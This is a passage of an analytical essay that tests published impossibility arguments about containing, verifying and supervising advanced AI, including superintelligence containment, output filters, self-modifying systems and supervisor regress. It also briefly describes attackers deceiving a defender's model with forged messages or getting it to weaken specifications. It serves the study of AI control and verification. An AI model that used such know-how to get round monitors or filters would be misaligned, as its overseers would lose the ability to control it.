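Some claims about how hard verification must be also rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since turned out to be false. It said that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a proof checked in Lean, and Anthropic published its own refutation. Arguments that other problems are hard because 3-SAT takes exponential time have lost that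 support. The new algorithms may not speed up the automatic provers that rely on solving such problems, because an algorithm can be faster on enormous inputs without being faster on inputs that arise in practice.

The refutation does not affect the budget theorem, because the theorem's proof assumes nothing about 3-SAT or any other problem. If a checker answers too quickly, it gets the program d_T wrong, whatever algorithm it uses.

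## Judging published impossibility arguments about AI

Since 2016, several papers have used the halting problem, Rice's theorem and related results to argue that people cannot contain, verify or trust an advanced AI. If they are right, this is a problem for an AI defender too. Most of the theorems in these papers are correct, and the mistakes usually come in the step from the theorem to the conclusion. *Impossibility theorems in AI*, an online list, quotes a warning about that step from the computer scientist Richard Lipton. A proof that no method of type X can solve a problem is a reason to look carefully at methods outside X. Lipton complained that people who write impossibility proofs are often careless about whether X includes every method worth trying.

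### Five questions

A reader can put five questions to any argument of this kind:

1. Does it concern every program, rather than one that somebody chose?
2. Must the checker approve every program that meets the specification, without ever answering "unknown"?
3. Can the program run for an unlimited time?
4. Has anybody stated the property formally?
5. Does the system have to run or certify code that it did not choose?

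Unless every answer is yes, undecidability alone doesn't establish the conclusion, although the conclusion may be true for another reason. For example, if nobody has stated the property formally, Rice's theorem doesn't apply, but nobody can prove that a program has the property either.

The test builds on three questions that Pérez-Acle uses to decide whether the theorems about gatekeepers apply to a real system. Are programs written in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time? Does the rule concern a program's visible behavior rather than its text? Must a machine be able to check the evidence behind every rule? If all three answers are yes, no pair of rulebooks can sort all programs correctly. A defender wants checkable evidence in any case but can often decide which programs need it, so the questions about chosen programs and foreign code matter more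 to a defender.

### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, kept in perfect isolation while experts test it to decide whether to let it out. They define containment as having a strategy that stops the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise, so a strategy that also blocked some harmless actions would not count.

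The proof uses the host program that runs a guest and then opens the safe, but replaces opening the safe with harming humans. The host is fixed, and only the guest and its input vary. Even for this one program, no algorithm can tell for every input whether it will do harm, so replying that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs is not quite enough.

To apply their proof to a real machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, and that it has at least one operation that harms people. CSER disputed the first assumption, replying that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary, and that a machine that kept running arbitrary programs would hardly count as superintelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a disciplined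 person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER answered that such a person could carry out any program, but chooses programs for a reason and is not unpredictable in principle.

The reply could have gone further, because the danger comes from letting a guest's result trigger a harmful act, not from being able to run any program. Without its last line, the host is harmless whatever guests it runs. The useful place for a check is therefore between the result and the act.

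Such a check needs a definition of harm, and nobody has the one that the argument assumes. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that people have written a perfectly reliable control strategy in a precise programming language, and that harming humans is an explicit operation. Opening a safe can be a single instruction, but real harm depends on what happens in the world after the program has acted. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to prove an AI harmless, and it would be just as serious if the halting problem were solvable.

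Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification but dismissed it. They argued that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, whereas a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and take the state of the world as its input. This argument confuses a language with the programs written in it. The developers of seL4 wrote it in C, a general-purpose language, and still proved it correct. However, nobody has verified anything resembling a general AI.

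To show how hard prediction is, Alfonseca and colleagues cited about 40 five-state Turing machines that seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. The Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value now covers all of them, which weakens the example. No general method can decide whether every program halts, but people settled the question for these particular machines.

Unlike an earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), the 2021 paper concedes that the result excludes only a single algorithm for every case, and that in practice people would at best face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Even this is too pessimistic, since a checker that may answer "unknown" need never make an error. By contrast, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, a publicity piece from one co-author's institute, IMDEA Networks, announced that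 the researchers had shown that controlling a superintelligent AI would not be possible.

They showed that no gatekeeper can release every harmless machine and hold back every harmful one. People could still confine a machine until they had proved it harmless, or build a different one that is easier to reason about.

### An AI built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, start from the same theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They represent people's wishes with a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. No verifier can determine, for every AI, whether the judge would return true on every input, because an AI could run the verifier on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. But developers can start with a few components that they have proved aligned and combine them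 only in ways that preserve alignment. They can build infinitely many aligned AIs this way without having to check an arbitrary one.

Melo and colleagues also want every AI to be certain to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers of simple arithmetic. If the input has L bits, one could in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs and have the judge assess every output. The question is therefore decidable, but checking every input is impractical. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 6,272 bits, so it has about 10^1888 possible values.

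Their less demanding solution is to filter the network's outputs. The filter runs the judge on each output and replaces any that it rejects with a stock answer that it accepts. The judge therefore accepts every output of the filtered system, whatever the network does, though the system may become less useful.

Guarantees are harder to give for AI agents, because they call a model repeatedly and may never stop. A judge that approves outputs one at a time also gives no guarantee about the combined effect of those outputs. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, and suggest limiting the final states to around 32 so that human specialists can examine each one.

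The paper overstates what halting achieves. It claims that if an AI system is sure to halt, other questions about it are decidable too, including whether it is aligned. This holds only if the size of the input is also limited. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program (the guest) for n steps, and outputs 0 if the guest has stopped by then and 1 otherwise. This program always halts, but it outputs 0 for some n exactly when the guest eventually stops, so no algorithm can decide for every guest whether the program ever outputs 0. Halting isn't necessary for a proof either, since the seL4 kernel has been proved correct even though it runs for as long as its computer is on.

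The paper's advice to build alignment in rather than test for it is sound, and its filter is the kind of monitor that works even for programs nobody can analyse. How well the filter works depends on its judge, and Melo and colleagues call defining one the main difficulty in practice. They also admit that making alignment decidable doesn't make an AI aligned.

### A program that contradicts its own verifier

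Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at the same time, under strict definitions of all three terms. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. It is *trusted* if people assume it is safe. It is an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

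In the simplest version of the proof, the system A receives a program and answers "always stops", "doesn't always stop" or "don't know". The problem is this program:

```
H:
    if A(H) = "always stops": loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

If A answered "always stops", H would loop forever and A would have made a false claim. If A is safe, it never gives this answer, so H stops. This gives anyone who trusts A a short proof that H stops. But A can never give the right answer, so it is not an AGI. The full proof allows for systems that use randomness or don't always finish. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning, for finding paths through graphs, and for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of certain answers.

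The proof is correct, but no human could meet this definition of general intelligence. Suppose a program loops forever if a certain mathematician says it will stop, and stops otherwise. Her colleagues, who trust her never to say anything false, can work out that it will stop, but she can't say so without making it untrue.

The argument also depends on limiting A to three answers. If A could add a remark to its "don't know", it could truthfully say, "If I never make false claims, H stops." Anyone who trusts A would then know that H stops. A second AI could also determine directly whether H stops, because H doesn't run that AI.

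Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result does not cover looser definitions, which may still be useful in practice. They also distance themselves from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds can do what no machine can. The theorem means that a defender's AI will have to abstain on a program like H, but the defender can decline to run that program.

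### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the most ambitious argument, which covers both AI that stays the same and AI that modifies itself.

For AI that stays the same, Gumbau Mezquita's paper relies on the theorems of Rice and Gödel when the inputs are unlimited. For finite machines, it uses a theorem about first-order logic, the standard language of formal reasoning. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no general method can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations, and presents this as an answer to Melo and colleagues. But he grants that exhaustive search can decide the question for any one configuration, though this may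 take far too long. A defender has particular computers to protect, and can look for a proof about those that is shorter than an exhaustive search.

The treatment of self-modification is newer. An update rule turns each program into its next version. By the paper's theorem, if the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. This is a correct application of Rice's theorem to a new property.

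Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell people whether the next version of an AI system will be safe, even when they know that the current one is. The second conclusion is that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, which would mean that no AI can be both general and certifiably safe.

Neither conclusion follows, because the theorem concerns an algorithm that must also handle unsafe programs, while a defender starts with a version already proved safe. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update keeps the answer to input 0 but makes the program run forever on all other inputs. This update makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next one will not be.

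A different example shows that a system can keep changing and stay provably safe. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input and never answers 0. The update rule depends on the current version's answer to input 0. If that answer is even, the next version adds 2 to all the old answers. If it is odd, the next version always answers 0. The rule turns the program that always answers 1 into an unsafe one, so the theorem applies to the rule. But a program that always answers 2 becomes one that always answers 4, then 6, then 8, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, and a one-line proof shows that every version is safe.

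Gumbau Mezquita notes that the theorem no longer applies if the system permits only updates that never turn a safe program into an unsafe one. This restriction does sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement, as Gumbau Mezquita says, but a defender that installs any new version for which it has a valid safety proof can still improve a great deal. Because of Löb's theorem, however, it can't prove in its own proof system that every future proof in that system will have a true conclusion.

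Two of the paper's warnings about practice are useful. If a system starts running its new version before the check has finished, it acts for a while without a certificate. The defender can avoid this by keeping the old version running until the check finishes. The paper also considers checkers that watch a program's behavior only on a finite set of inputs and approve it whenever it behaves well on those. For any such checker, somebody can write programs that behave well on the inputs it watches and badly on all the others.

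Tests can cover only finitely many cases, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone. Gumbau Mezquita applies the same objection to every verifier that halts, since none can inspect infinitely many cases. But a verifier that checks a proof doesn't need to inspect cases one at a time, because a single step of the proof can cover infinitely many. The statement "the sum of two positive numbers is positive", for example, applies to every pair of positive numbers.

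### Who checks the checker?

Some researchers hope to have AI systems supervise one another, for example through debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Gumbau Mezquita argues that such supervision leads to an endless regress. A supervisor weaker than the AI it watches will miss some violations, and one strong enough to catch them all is itself a general AI that needs supervision, so the last supervisor always goes unchecked.

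The weak step is the claim that an adequate supervisor must be as powerful as the system it supervises. A proof checker is a small program that always finishes and never rewrites itself, and it can check the work of an AI far more capable than its programmers. Melo and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that establishing a property of one computer requires a much bigger computer, which in turn requires an even bigger one. That is roughly true if the method is to try every state, but not if it is to check a proof.

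A proof checker helps only when there is a formal statement to prove. Debate and similar schemes are for work that nobody can specify formally, such as giving good advice, and the regress is a fair worry there. It is also a fair worry for AI control, in which a trusted model reviews or rewrites code from an untrusted one. Pérez-Acle notes that its guarantees are empirical.

The regress has an older and more general form. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, observed that people can trust a proof only as far as they trust whoever or whatever checked it. Something else has to check the checker, and the chain typically ends with a human whom nobody can verify. A checker that verifies itself doesn't solve this, because a faulty one might approve itself. Yampolskiy concluded that no proof gives complete certainty, only a probability of being correct that rises with more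 checking.

This argument applies to every proof, so a defender can't avoid it by choosing a program that is easy to verify. But it has little to do with undecidability, and Yampolskiy mentions Rice's theorem only in a list of additional obstacles. The argument applies just as well to an engineer's calculation that a bridge will hold. It also concerns how sure people can be that a program is secure, and their uncertainty isn't enough for an attacker, who needs a real flaw in the program that every checker missed.

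Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey more than 40 impossibility results and record which have proofs. They describe unverifiability as a corollary of Rice's theorem, although the 2016 argument rests on the regress. They conclude that proofs of "100% guarantees" of safety are unattainable, partly because deductive systems have limits and partly because AI operates in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows.

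The first reason fails for any program that has a proof, such as the copy routine. The second is right because the real processor may differ from the one the proof describes. A perfect method for deciding whether programs halt would not solve this problem.

The survey's details are more careful than its conclusion. Yampolskiy had argued elsewhere that humans cannot safely control a superior intelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that this proof works only in degenerate conditions, where a command refers to itself paradoxically, and that it would equally show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves. They take this as a sign that researchers need a better definition of control. They also say that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable, which is all that people expect from most security measures.

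### Reading another AI's source code

The LessWrong post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* applies the theorem to AIs that examine each other. Writers on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, often imagine one AI reading another's source code to predict how it will act, such as whether it would give in to blackmail. The post objects that no program can do this reliably for arbitrary code, and that an AI could not even identify its own decision theory this way.

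This argument does better on the test than most, because an AI that reads a stranger's code did not choose that code. A stranger with something to hide can write code that defeats any particular analysis. The AI can still answer "unknown" and refuse to deal with the stranger.

An AI that wants others to trust it has good reason to make its code easy to read and to supply a proof. One reply to the post mentioned Idris and Coq, languages whose type checkers can guarantee that a program halts. Two AIs that want to cooperate could use such methods if each can also confirm that the code it has read is the code the other is running. The code for an AI's own decision theory is one particular program, and Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from proving things about it.

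The post omits a more immediate obstacle. The source code of a modern AI model is short and mostly describes how to multiply large tables of numbers. The model's behavior depends on those numbers, which come from training, and neither the developers nor another AI can work out that behavior simply by reading them.

### The defender's software and its learned model

The arguments above affect the two parts of an AI defender differently. One part is conventional software: the operating system, the network and encryption code, the program that installs updates, and the program that runs the AI model. The other is the learned model.

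The defender can choose the conventional software and refuse or sandbox foreign code, so the answer is clearly yes for only one of the five questions, the one about a formal property. None of the published impossibility arguments shows that such a defender must leave a flaw in this software. The proofs may take a lot of work, though, and the defender will still depend on its hardware.

No comparable proof exists for the learned model. Undecidability isn't the reason, since a model with a fixed number of layers and a limited input length always finishes, and it has only finitely many possible inputs to check. But a language model that reads 1,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4699 possible inputs, which is far too many to try.

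The bigger problem is that nobody knows what to prove. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Its developers can add a last step that keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, and prove that it always stays there. But they can't prove that the estimate is high only for pictures of cats, because nobody has a formal definition of a picture of a cat. A defender's model has to classify inputs by criteria that are at least as vague, such as whether a message is an attempt to deceive it. In its reply, CSER shows only that the effects of AI programs are not unpredictable in principle, and warns that complex programs may still have unintended consequences.

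A model can write proved software even if nothing has been proved about the model itself, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs. But an attacker might trick the model into weakening a specification, so the defender needs a way to protect specifications that doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

Proved software can also limit what the model does, as the filter of Melo and colleagues does. Suppose the model manages a company's files, and a small proved program blocks any action that would make a secret file public. The program has to keep track of earlier actions, because copying a secret file into a shared folder and opening that folder to the public a week later may each look harmless, but together they publish the file. An attacker who fools the model with a forged message from the director still can't get the file published. But if the model also decides which files are secret,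 the attacker only has to persuade it that the file isn't secret.

Several common objections to the idea of unhackable systems have nothing to do with undecidability, so the theorems of Turing and Rice do not support them. Even if somebody could solve the halting problem, a specification might leave out something that users care about, false sensor readings might lead a correct program to do the wrong thing, an intruder might tamper with the chips, and a cleverly worded message might mislead a learned model. Each of these objections needs its own evidence and may be strong or weak in a particular case. Showing that Alfonseca or Gumbau Mezquita claimed too much does not answer them.
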